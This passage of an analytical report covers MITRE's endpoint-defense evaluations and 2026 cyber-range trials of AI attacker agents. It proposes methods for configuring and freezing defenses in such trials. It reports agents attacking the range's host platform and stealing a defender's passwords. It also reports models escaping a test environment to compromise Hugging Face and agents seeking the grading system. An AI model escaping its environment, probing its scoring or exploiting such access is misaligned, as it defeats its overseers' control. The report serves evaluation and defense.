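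Another source of error is the substeps that MITRE marks as "not applicable" because a product doesn't support an operating system or a technical problem stops MITRE from completing the step. Cynet points out that these substeps should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator, and that some vendors count them as misses when describing competitors' results. Suppose a product has no Mac version, so only 60 of the 80 substeps apply, and it detects 45 of them at first and 57 after configuration changes. Its detection rate rises from 75% to 95%. A competitor who divides the first 45 detections by all 80 substeps would report 56%, and anyone who compared that with the 95% would think the changes added 39 percentage points instead of 20.

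Trend Micro's 2025 results, listed as "after configuration change", included 100% analytic coverage of major attack steps and 100% coverage of the cloud part of the attack for both detection and protection. The gain can't be calculated without the first-run results, and the major-step figure would be a poor basis for it anyway, because vendors usually count a whole step as detected if their product catches any of its several substeps. Cynet calculates that in the 2023 round, a product could claim 100% by detecting one substep in each of the 19 steps and missing the other 124 substeps.

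Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike had advertised 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 attack, although it missed 22 of the 174 substeps. According to ThreatDown's *2023 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluation results*, Malwarebytes alerted on all 19 steps that year with no configuration changes. Its published visibility covered 118 of 143 substeps.

So Trend Micro may have covered every major step in the first run too. If it did, the changes didn't affect the figure it advertised, though they might have improved its results on many substeps. Trend Micro also says that its product produced far fewer alerts than in 2024, but the two tests used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the changes made during the 2025 test added or removed alerts.

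Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Configuration changes can't explain the rise by themselves, because MITRE allowed them in both years. Techzine attributes the rise to the departure of weaker participants. The number of vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said that vendors that dropped out often had too few staff or too little time. Presumably they would also have found it hardest to make many changes in a single day.

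The average for 2025 may also mix first-run results with results after changes, as the vendors' announcements do. A careful comparison would need first-run results from all eleven vendors.

### Why a gain is hard to interpret

Even an exact before-and-after figure does not show what the vendor changed. A vendor that gains 28 substeps may have switched on one general function or written 28 rules that each match one command. In the second case, the gain is little evidence of how well the product would detect attacks that the vendor has not seen.

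The number of detections per change is some evidence of whether a change was tailored to the test. WithSecure says that its one change in 2023 was not specific to MITRE's test. The 41 flagged detections support this, because a rule written for a single command could hardly fire on dozens of substeps. WithSecure suspects that other vendors used changes to improve "their specific detections for MITRE tests". It may well be right, but a large gain isn't enough to prove it, because WithSecure's own large gain seems to have come from a general change.

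A general change isn't always an improvement, since it may also produce more false positives. Shen and colleagues call the lack of false-positive figures an important gap in the data through 2022. WithSecure argues that making everything visible in the way MITRE expects would bury important information in noise.

The 2024 data are better in this respect. According to MITRE's description, which Palo Alto Networks reproduces, MITRE recorded the number of alerts separately for the first run and for the run after configuration changes. A reader could therefore see if a product gained five detections but its alerts rose from 200 to 20,000. The two totals are comparable only if MITRE repeated the same steps, because a retest of a few substeps will produce fewer alerts than the full attack. The description does not mention separate false-positive rates for the two runs.

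Testing a changed product on other variants of the attack would be more informative than any of these counts. Outsiders mostly can't do this because, as Shen and colleagues note, MITRE publishes the products' detections but not the underlying system logs and network events. ArcSight is a partial exception, because customers could run both of its published rule sets on their own logs for a week and count the extra alerts.

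A small gain can also be misleading. Exabeam says that before or during the 2023 round, many vendors added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to the threat intelligence in their products. It doesn't name the vendors or give its evidence, so this serious accusation has little public support. If it is true, a vendor could have fitted its product to the attack and still reported no configuration changes.

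Finally, counts of substeps give each one equal weight, even though some matter more than others. In one of the 2022 attacks that Shen and colleagues reconstructed, the intruder used a standard Windows program to load a malicious file called adb.dll, which carried out the steps that followed. A product that missed this event would have had trouble connecting the later activity to the original break-in. Missing another event in the attack, when Microsoft Word loaded a different file, would not have affected that connection. A configuration change that recovered the first event would be much more useful to an investigator than one that recovered the second, but each would add one substep to the vendor's total.

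Techzine, citing Forrester, reports that in 2024 one missed alert could count as two failures, because some substep results depended on success at an earlier stage. A vendor that fixed the first failure might therefore have gained two detections from one improvement.

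## How defender configuration affects current trials of AI attackers

MITRE's evaluations use a scripted attack to test the defense. An AI intrusion trial instead tests the attacker, an AI agent that tries to break into and move through a cyber range, and its results depend on how strong the range's defense is. If the defense is weak, the trial overstates the danger, because the agent may succeed only against networks that still use default passwords. A very strong defense can hide the danger, because an agent that could get into most companies may still fail against it.

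The result therefore depends on the defender configuration, meaning everything that determines the defense in a trial: products, versions, settings, rules, staffing and authority to respond. If the defender is an AI agent too, the configuration also includes its model, instructions and the passwords it holds.

The incentives also differ. A vendor in MITRE's evaluations sets up its own defense and wants it to do well. In three prominent trials from 2026, the people running the trial set up the defense, sometimes with a partner. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but other conflicts are possible. For example, a company that sells AI defenders benefits if the attacker breaches a network without them but fails when they are present.

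### The same networks with and without AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested the effect of the defense directly by having an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without AI defenders. Some defenders ran on Opus 4.6 and others on alias2-mini, a smaller model that organizations can run on their own hardware.

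Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, or for CYBER RANGES, which provides ranges to military and government clients. The paper concludes that ranges need AI defenders and that small models can be competent ones. Both companies stand to gain from these conclusions, yet the paper declares no competing interests. It does, however, report in detail how alias2-mini failed.

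The first set of trials used two networks on MHBench, an open-source platform. The researchers put a target file on each host and gave the attacker 60 minutes to collect as many as it could. They tried three ways of placing the defenders:

| Defense | Files captured, 6-host network | Files captured, 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
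| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One central defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The two defender models did almost equally well. (The paper's introduction says that the capture rate fell from 100% to 0% on both networks, but on the larger one it fell from 67%.)

Defending one machine made little difference because the attacker could go around it. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw, so the attacker used the undefended one. The larger network had ten web servers with that flaw.

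In one trial on the larger network, the only defender was on a database server that the attacker never reached, even in the undefended run. The attacker captured 20 files, as many as with no defense. The paper gives this defender a success rate of 33% because it counts all ten uncaptured files in the defender's favor. An undefended network would also score 33% by that measure.

The zeros should also be read with caution. On the 30-host network, the defenders got them by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable, although their instructions were to keep the services running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report how many files the attacker captured, but not whether anyone could still use the network. Making servers unreachable stops nearly any intruder, so this result is little evidence of whether the attacker could get into a network that people were using. The products that blocked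 harmless activity in MITRE's 2025 protection test had a milder form of the same fault, but MITRE tested for it and found it.

### Two larger networks

The second set of trials used two private scenarios from CYBER RANGES. One imitates a technology company's network, and the other links a healthcare provider with a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker knew only the addresses of some outward-facing machines.

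This time the researchers counted the hosts over which the attacker gained full control:

| Network | Defender | Hosts taken | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 13 hosts | None, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min |
| Company, 13 hosts | None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company, 13 hosts | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company, 13 hosts | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organizations, 15 hosts | None, four sessions | 3, 8, 3 and 16 | 4 to 22 h |
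| Two organizations, 15 hosts | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organizations, 15 hosts | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

(The count of 16 includes machines beyond the 15 that the researchers had listed.)

In the undefended company network, the attacker got from machine to machine with default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software vulnerabilities. The 11 hosts it captured are good evidence that it can take advantage of careless password management, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against a company that manages its passwords well.

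The Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, which had recorded the password changes, and found a new administrator password. This was the defender's mistake, but the designers of the range had made it possible by leaving those factory passwords in place. With different starting settings, a trial between the same two agents might have had a different winner.

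The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It then did very little that helped. It changed no domain passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts in roughly the time it had needed without a defender. A reader told only that the network had an active AI defender would badly overestimate the resistance the attacker faced.

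It isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the model. The researchers wrote and tested the defender's instructions with Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini. They argue that better instructions could close the gap, which is plausible but untested.

#### How much the defenders changed

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the Opus 4.6 defender reduced the number of compromised hosts by 45%, from 11 to 6. But one of the two undefended sessions also ended with six compromised hosts, after some workstations crashed. With one defended run per model, the drop could be partly chance. The length of the attack is better evidence that the defender helped, since the defended session took 12 hours, far longer than either undefended one. They also say that defenses vary between runs and that single runs are not enough to assess them.

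The results for the two linked organizations are even harder to attribute to the defenders. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls, and watched the internal network while the attacks hit the outer one. The attacker still took nothing. According to the paper, the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

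The attacker also had less time in the two defended runs, which the researchers ended within seven hours because it had stopped making progress. Without a defender, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organizations, and it took only three hosts in the first session, which lasted about four hours. It is therefore fairer to compare the zero hosts taken in the defended runs with those three than with the 16 taken over all the sessions.

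According to the abstract, AI defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55% "across evaluated scenarios". The 55% seems to be the six hosts taken despite a defender, divided by the eleven taken without one. The range leaves out every trial with a single defended machine, as well as the result for the alias2-mini defender, where 11 of 13 hosts (85%) fell.

The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it made a lot of noise, so they concede that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect intruders.

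The paper presents it as an advantage that the range will stay difficult because attackers and defenders will both improve as models do. That is useful for training exercises, but it makes danger harder to measure. If next year's attacker also takes six hosts, but from a much better defender, it will get the same score as this year's attacker despite being far more capable. A new defender model is a configuration change, and it needs to be marked in the results as clearly as MITRE flags a vendor's new rule.

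### Host defenses and warning signs in AgentCyberRange

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built defenses into some of their ranges from the start. Their June paper, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, from Fudan University in China, tested six AI systems on eight ranges with 156 hosts. Only 43 of the hosts were on an intended attack path, and the rest were decoys. The systems started from exposed services and tried to take over as many hosts as they could.

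Some ranges had anti-virus software, EDR-like tools or honeypots (fake services that only an intruder has a reason to access). In selected ranges, an AI agent simulated a defender and reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. One range had a monitoring program that quarantined suspicious files and stopped suspicious processes.

The authors are academics with a safety lab that promotes independent testing, and they have no obvious defensive product to sell. But they benefit if other people use their benchmark, so they have a reason to make it difficult but not impossible.

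OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in this trial, succeeding on 31.7% of the tasks in these ranges on average over three attempts. The other systems managed between 5.7% and 15.0%. The trial doesn't show how much the defenses held GPT-5.5 back, because these averages combine ranges with and without defenses, and the paper does not report running the same range with its defenses switched off. Comparing defended ranges with undefended ones wouldn't show this either, because their layouts and vulnerabilities also differ.

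Liu and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warning logs that could expose them to a real defender. They don't give counts for each system or run, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 succeeded more quietly than the other systems or set off more alarms on more machines.

The warnings also had no direct effect on the score, because the benchmark counts a host as compromised when the agent leaves a marker file on it. An agent that touched every honeypot would get the same score as one that touched none, unless a defense in that range reacted and stopped it.

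The instructions may have encouraged the noise. The paper's example instructions tell the agent to "iterate aggressively" and keep moving, and don't mention that anyone might be watching. But the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was noisy even though it had been told to be quiet, so instructions are probably not the whole explanation.

The paper also reports that agents could regain their foothold after anti-virus software removed one of their files, and concludes that simple signature-based blocking is often not enough. This may well be true, but how far it applies to a particular company depends on which product the researchers used, how they configured it and how recent its signatures were. The paper gives none of these details.

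### A hardened network with no security team

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a much harder target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its earlier range, called The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

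| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI built the range over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI has no security product to sell. On November 5, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. The partnership is relevant because SpecterOps helped design the defense, but there is no sign that it affected the test. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", which suggests that AISI meant it to be hard.

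The range was a serious obstacle, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, and luck is a poor explanation for that. A model that got in three times out of four on average would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all these runs were against one network, so they are better evidence of the model's consistency than of its chances against other defenses.

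#### No active defenders

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find a way through a hardened network, but weak evidence that they could do so before defenders stopped them.

A security team would have had plenty of time to react in most runs. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, while the AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that detected their attackers did so within about two hours. Those attackers ran on an older, noisy model, so the detection times may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

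There is some evidence that the lack of defenders in Zero Energy removed a difficult part of the task. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the individual network attack challenges but only 52% on the evasion challenges. On these challenges, it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

Many organizations have nobody watching their alerts at night, and an alert doesn't stop an attacker if nobody reads it. The test result applies more directly to these organizations than to those with round-the-clock monitoring.

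#### Extra access from a setup error

Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access than AISI intended. The error matters only for successful attacks that used this extra access. Those runs show what the model can do after someone has made this mistake, which is a weaker result than breaking into the network as AISI designed it.

Repeating a trial twelve times reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't correct a faulty setup, which can bias all twelve runs in the same direction.

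The error casts doubt on how secure the network was, but may cast much less doubt on how quickly the models are improving. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same extra access, its failures show that the access was not enough and that the newer models are better attackers.

When NSS Labs tested CrowdStrike's product, it failed to enable prevention properly, and the mistake hurt CrowdStrike. The same mistake in an AI intrusion trial would make the attacker look more dangerous than it is.

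AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This changed the attacker rather than the defense, so the result shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in AgentCyberRange when Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, which they excluded from the model's success rate.

#### What counts as a hardened target

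The defender configuration can also affect a model's official risk rating. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by planning and carrying out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that, according to AISI, the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

AISI saw GPT-6 Astra get through a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular, however, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", though it still considered the model a meaningful risk to real systems.

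Both findings can be correct because the two organizations used different targets, and Zero Energy had the setup error and no active defenders. "Hardened" could mean that a network has good passwords and few known vulnerabilities, or that someone is watching and can cut off an intruder. A model might reach the threshold under the first definition but not the second.

### What the trials disclose about the defense

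Reports on the trials of AI attackers give less information about the defense than MITRE's published configurations do, or give it less consistently. The table's entry for AISI covers the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Detail | Dynamic Cyber Ranges | AgentCyberRange | AISI's abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Main monitoring tools in the company network | Exact for the attackers, none for the defenses | Names of the attacking models |
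| Rules | Example instructions for the defenders, and some counts of firewall rules | General descriptions | A threat-modelled network whose design passed through a security review |
| Alert settings | Alert counts, but not the settings behind them | None | None |
| Changes between runs | Researchers revised instructions during development | The software resets each range | None mentioned |

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, some attackers targeted the platform hosting the range when the defense blocked them. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a machine that both agents shared and used the administrator passwords in them to bypass the defense. The researchers then changed the setup substantially by telling attackers to leave the platform alone and moving the two agents to separate machines.

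These repairs were sensible, and without them the trials would have measured the wrong thing. But the paper doesn't mark which published runs came before or after each revision of the instructions. It has no equivalent of MITRE's configuration-change flag, so readers can't check whether two runs shown side by side used the same rules.

AgentCyberRange's software clears each range after a run, so an attacker can't benefit from damage done in the previous run. Liu and colleagues have also put the setups online, so other researchers can inspect the defenses and repeat the trial. By contrast, the CYBER RANGES scenarios are private, and the paper leaves out host names because of a non-disclosure requirement.

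But publishing everything can let an AI attacker look up the solutions. In a preliminary test on a commercial practice network, the Opus 4.6 attacker captured 19 of 27 targets, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it had used published solutions. They could verify only 14 of the captures as legitimate.

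## How to fix the defender's configuration before an AI intrusion trial

Current guidance on AI evaluation offers little help with setting up the defense in an AI intrusion trial. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves evaluations of agents out of its best-practice document, partly because they raise extra questions such as how to configure the test environment. It refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Unlike a benchmark question, a defended network may change in response to what the model does. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

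An AI intrusion trial can borrow from anti-malware testers, who have much more detailed rules about configuring products, and from scientists, who have long registered their plans before collecting data. Neither source covers everything, and the proposals that fill the gaps here are untested inferences from problems in MITRE's evaluations and the 2026 trials.

### Who chooses

Testing laboratories give vendors different amounts of control. According to its *test modules under windows protection*, AV-TEST installs products for home users with default settings but lets manufacturers specify the configuration of corporate products. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* prescribes a standardized configuration on identical systems. It also prescribes the vendor's recommended configuration for products that integrate directly into the operating system or browser.

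In an AI intrusion trial, both the defense vendor and the developer of the attacking model have a stake in how the defense is configured. The developer may want a strong defense to keep the model's risk rating down, or a weak one to make a demonstration more impressive. Neither company should have the final say on the configuration, so the evaluator could appoint a team to set it that does not run the attacks and has no financial tie to either company.

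The vendor should still be able to check the configuration. AMTSO gives vendors that formally take part in a test the right to audit their product's configuration. It also considers a result unfair if the tester misconfigured the product or disabled features without agreement in the test plan. These rules protect vendors, which is unsurprising because vendors such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Sophos helped write them. But an audit might have prevented the NSS Labs dispute, and a vendor can audit the configuration without controlling it. The evaluator can ask the vendor for written corrections, decide which to accept and publish the list.

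The developer of the attacking model should not see the configuration until scoring is over, because it could otherwise train or instruct the model for that particular network.

### What to record and freeze

AMTSO requires a test plan that states the products or versions, the configurations and the functions under test. Testers must notify vendors of the plan at least five business days before the test starts. Since the exact version may not be known by then, the plan can give a policy instead, such as "most recent major release". For an AI trial, the evaluator should replace any such policy with exact versions before the first scored run.

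| Item | What to write down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Versions, modules, and which machines have a sensor | AMTSO for versions, otherwise proposed |
| Settings and rules | A full export, including exceptions and anything left at its default | AMTSO for the configuration, proposed for the export |
| Cloud updates | Whether they are on, and the versions at the start and end | AMTSO |
| Staffing | How many people watch the alerts, at what hours and with what experience | Proposed |
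| Authority to respond | What defenders may do without asking, such as isolating a machine | Proposed |
| Attacker's starting access | Accounts, machines, network routes and information | Proposed |
| Harmless activity | Simulated users, and services that must keep running | AMTSO for false-positive cases, otherwise proposed |

Analysts' authority to respond is easy to forget when fixing the configuration. An analyst who can disconnect a server at 2 a.m. provides a very different defense from one who has to wake a manager first, even if both have the same product and see the same alert.

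The information given to the attacker also strongly affects the results. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on their ranges with different levels of help. At the lowest level, an agent gets only the address of the entry point. At the next, it also gets the network layout, and at the highest it gets specific vulnerabilities and hints. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% with more concrete hints, although the networks were the same. A report that gave only the defender's settings would not explain this difference.

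AMTSO also requires participating vendors to disclose known differences between the tested product and what typical users get. This requirement is meant to expose the "golden sample", a version built to do especially well in a test and never distributed to ordinary users. An AI trial can also have a golden sample if its defense relies on rules that no real organization has.

#### Registering the plan

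In science, preregistration means filing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this to AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all of it before collecting data. They may depart from the plan, but the final report has to explain how and why. Carro and colleagues note that AISI has reported using preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

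The registration can stay private or go only to a trusted third party, which suits an intrusion trial because an attacking agent with web access might find a public plan. To prove later that the plan didn't change, the evaluator can publish a hash of the configuration file before the first run and the file itself after the last one. Anyone can then recompute the hash, which won't match the published one if even one setting in the file has been altered.

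#### Products that depend on the cloud

A hash can't freeze a product that gets part of its protection from the vendor's servers. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) warns that such products cannot be "frozen", and that testing them one after another introduces a bias because the vendors of products tested later have had more time to learn about the threat.

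In an AI intrusion trial, this bias would favor the model tested first. If the cloud service analyzes the first model's tools on Monday, it may recognize the same tools when the second model uses them on Tuesday. AMTSO recommends synchronizing the tests or running many of them over a longer period. With only twenty runs per model, alternating between the models is a reasonable substitute, since any drift then affects both about equally.

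Disconnecting the product from the cloud would make the defense stable, but weaker than the one customers have. AMTSO suggests doing this as a separate test of how well a product works during network problems, which seems right.

Ordinary updates can continue during the trial. AMTSO allows them and forbids only revisions that a vendor makes with the "specific intent" of affecting the test, such as a feature tuned to a known test environment. Intent is hard to prove, so the evaluator should also log the versions and the traffic to the vendor's servers.

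### Several presets, with held-out attacks for scoring

No single configuration represents every organization that an AI agent might attack. The evaluator can therefore prepare several and run each attacker against all of them:

| Preset | Who sets it up | What they see beforehand | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The configuration team | Evidence of what customers normally use | How the attacker does against ordinary organizations |
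| Expert-hardened | Outside security engineers, with a fixed number of hours | The network, but no attacks | How it does against a well-prepared organization |
| Tuned | The same engineers, with extra hours | The network and recordings of pilot attacks | How much experience of AI attackers helps the defense |

Here "default" means the settings that most customers use, even where these differ from the factory settings.

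Different readers will care about different presets. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting and regulatory compliance. An insurer that covers thousands of small businesses would look mainly at the default preset, and a regulator responsible for power companies would have more use for the hardened one, so averaging the presets would help neither.

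The tuned preset resembles MITRE's retest day in that engineers improve the defense after seeing an attack. However, the score comes from a held-out attack, so a rule that matches only one command from the pilot adds little to it. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar split for models under development, in which evaluators specify in advance which tests will track progress and which they will save for the finished model. NIST has started a program that also keeps test data hidden from models before the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, though it will focus initially on models that process images as well as text.

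Holding out an attack is less straightforward when an AI agent chooses its own steps, because there is no script to keep secret. The evaluator can still keep the engineers from seeing the entry point, the target, the attacker's instructions and any recordings of the models to be scored. For example, if an older model in the pilot attacks starts from a vulnerable web server and looks for the customer database, the scored attacks could start from a stolen employee account and aim for the backup system. The engineers should still know the network, because real defenders know theirs.

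Pilot runs should not count toward the score, and the evaluator should use them to settle the attacker's setup as well as the defender's. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used their early sessions to take over the networks and to compare ways of organizing the attacking agents. They then chose a team of communicating agents for the trials with AI defenders on the private CYBER RANGES networks. Some of the undefended sessions may therefore have used a different attacker setup from the defended ones, which would make it harder to tell how much the defenders helped.

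### Defenders that adapt

One objection to fixing the configuration is that real security staff write new rules and reset passwords during an intrusion. A defense that can't do this may make the attacker look more dangerous than it is.

The evaluator can allow all this by fixing the rules for adapting and leaving the defender free to choose its actions. For an AI defender, the plan should specify the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, time and computing budget, and how long the defender has before the attack begins. In the MHBench trials, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that alias2-mini finished its initial hardening in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus 4.6 in 4 to 15. A five-minute head start would therefore always be long enough for alias2-mini but often too short for Opus 4.6.

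AMTSO's distinction between general updates and changes aimed at the test suggests how to separate adaptation from configuration changes. A defender agent that blocks an address because it has just detected a scan from there is adapting, but an engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions after watching the sixth run is changing the configuration, even if the new instructions are better.

The evaluator should set a separate rule for the defender's memory. If the defender keeps notes from one run to the next, the twentieth attack meets a more experienced defender than the first. The simplest solution is to erase the notes after every run. If the evaluator wants to study learning over time, each attacking model should get its own copy of the defender, starting from the same state. Human analysts' memories can't be erased, so the evaluator should bring in new people or alternate the attackers.

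A company that hosts a defender model may also update or withdraw it between annual trials. A model that runs on the evaluator's own hardware, as alias2-mini can, could stay unchanged for years and serve as a fixed baseline. It would gradually become less representative of current defenders, so the evaluator would also need to test a current model and should report the two sets of results separately.

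Simulating the response is cheaper than using an AI or human defender. In a 2026 overview, AISI listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties among the features its ranges lacked. An alert penalty could stand in for a security team by, for example, disconnecting a machine 30 minutes after its first high-severity alert. This is cruder than a real analyst, but it applies the same rule to every attacker and penalizes noisy ones.

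### Checking the range before scoring

Writing down the configuration does not guarantee that the range matches it. AISI discovered a setup error that gave its attackers extra access, and a short check with the attacker's own account might have caught it. The following sequence is a proposal, apart from the features noted below it:

1. Trigger a harmless event for each type of data the sensors should collect, on every machine, and find it in the console.
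2. Run a sample that the product should certainly block, if blocking is part of the plan.
3. Log in with the attacker's starting account and list every machine, file and password within reach. Compare the list with the plan.
4. Have the defenders try each response they are allowed to use, such as isolating a spare machine.
5. Have simulated employees open files, send mail and use the internal websites.
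6. Restore the saved state of the range and confirm that its settings match the registered file.

Someone who didn't build the range should do the third check, because the builder may share the assumption that caused the mistake. The fifth check is worth repeating during and after each run. It would have exposed the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable.

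AMTSO supports parts of this by letting testers ask vendors for a way to confirm that a product's cloud connection works, and by encouraging vendors to supply tools for validating the configuration. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to run pilot tests before the full data collection, adjust the protocol if they find problems, and document every change.

A check at the start won't catch a sensor that fails mid-trial. AMTSO recommends a matching control system as a reference for how threats and systems behave. In an AI trial, the evaluator could also run a control attack, such as one of the scripted attacks that MITRE publishes, before, between and after the scored runs. If the defense detects 40 of the control attack's steps on the first day and 12 on the third, the defense has changed, since the attack is the same.

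AMTSO requires testers who see a significant anomaly, such as a fall in detection from 90% to 0%, to try to resolve it with the vendor before calling the product defective. In an AI trial, the anomaly to look out for is often a surprising success. If a model that struggled in every pilot takes over the whole network in ten minutes, the evaluator should check the range before reporting a breakthrough.

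### Keeping settings and grading out of the agent's reach

The rest of the procedure is pointless if the agent can read the defender's rules or edit its own score. PYMNTS reports that NIST launched its program after OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August 2026 "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Evaluators should therefore assume that a capable agent may look for the grading system even if it isn't told to.

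Liu and colleagues' software checks outcomes in isolation from the agent and looks for evidence of any reported success on the target machines. The same separation should apply to the defense. The evaluator should keep the master copy of the settings, the defender's instructions and the grading code on machines that the range can't reach and that don't share its passwords. Logs can leave the range through a one-way connection.

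Products that depend on the cloud make this harder because they need an outside connection. AMTSO advises testers to filter traffic at the gateway and give full access only to the addresses, ports and protocols the products require. It wrote this advice in 2009 with malware in mind. An AI agent can deliberately search the filter for a way through, so the evaluator should have someone attack the filter before the trial.

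If the agent reaches the settings or the grading anyway, the evaluator should stop the run and report it separately, rather than count it as a successful or failed intrusion, because an agent's ability to get out of the range is also an important finding.

### When something goes wrong midway

Some faults will get past these checks. The plan should define a fault in advance, because an evaluator who has already seen the results will be tempted to call every disappointing one a fault. A workable definition is any difference between the range and the registered plan. For example, it is a fault if the attacker gets an administrator's account when the plan specified one ordinary account. But if the plan leaves factory passwords on the monitoring tools, an attack that uses them counts as a result, even if the designers now regret the plan.

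When the evaluator finds a fault, or decides for some other reason to change the defense, it should:

1. Pause the trial and log what changed, when, why and on whose decision.
2. Keep all earlier results and label them with the old configuration.
3. Register the new configuration and repeat the checks.
4. Rerun every model under the new configuration, including those that had already finished.
5. Report both sets of results.

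The first and last steps follow published advice. AMTSO requires testers to notify vendors of significant changes to the test plan, and Carro and colleagues want every deviation included in the final report. Rerunning every model is an inference from MITRE's evaluations. Readers could see from the flag that a vendor had changed something, but they still had to compare results from different procedures.

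The plan also needs a rule for interrupted runs. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving out that run gives 11 of 11, and counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12, so the choice hardly matters. But if five of the twelve runs had crashed, the success rate could have been anywhere from 58% to 100%, depending on how AISI counted them. The plan could require a replacement for any run that fails for technical reasons, with the decision made by someone who doesn't know how far the attacker had got. The report should still give the number of interrupted runs.

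### An example with two models

Suppose an evaluator plans to run two AI models, A and B, twenty times each against the same network. Model A goes first and reaches the target in 15 runs. The evaluator then notices that the rule for detecting password guessing was off, contrary to the plan, and turns it on. Model B then reaches the target in 7 runs.

Model A's success rate is 75% and model B's is 35%, a difference of 40 percentage points with a 95% uncertainty interval from 9 to 62 points. Since the interval excludes zero, the evaluator might announce that model A is more dangerous.

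This conclusion would be unsound because each model faced a different defense, so the results don't show which is the better attacker. If the rule has no effect, A is probably better. If the rule would also have cut A's success rate to 35%, the models are equally good. If B would have succeeded 90% of the time without it, B is better.

More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not separate the model's effect from the rule's. With 2,000 runs per model and the same success rates, the interval would be about 37 to 43 points.

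So the evaluator keeps the first results and runs both models twenty more times with the rule on, alternating between them:

| Runs | Password-guessing rule | Model | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
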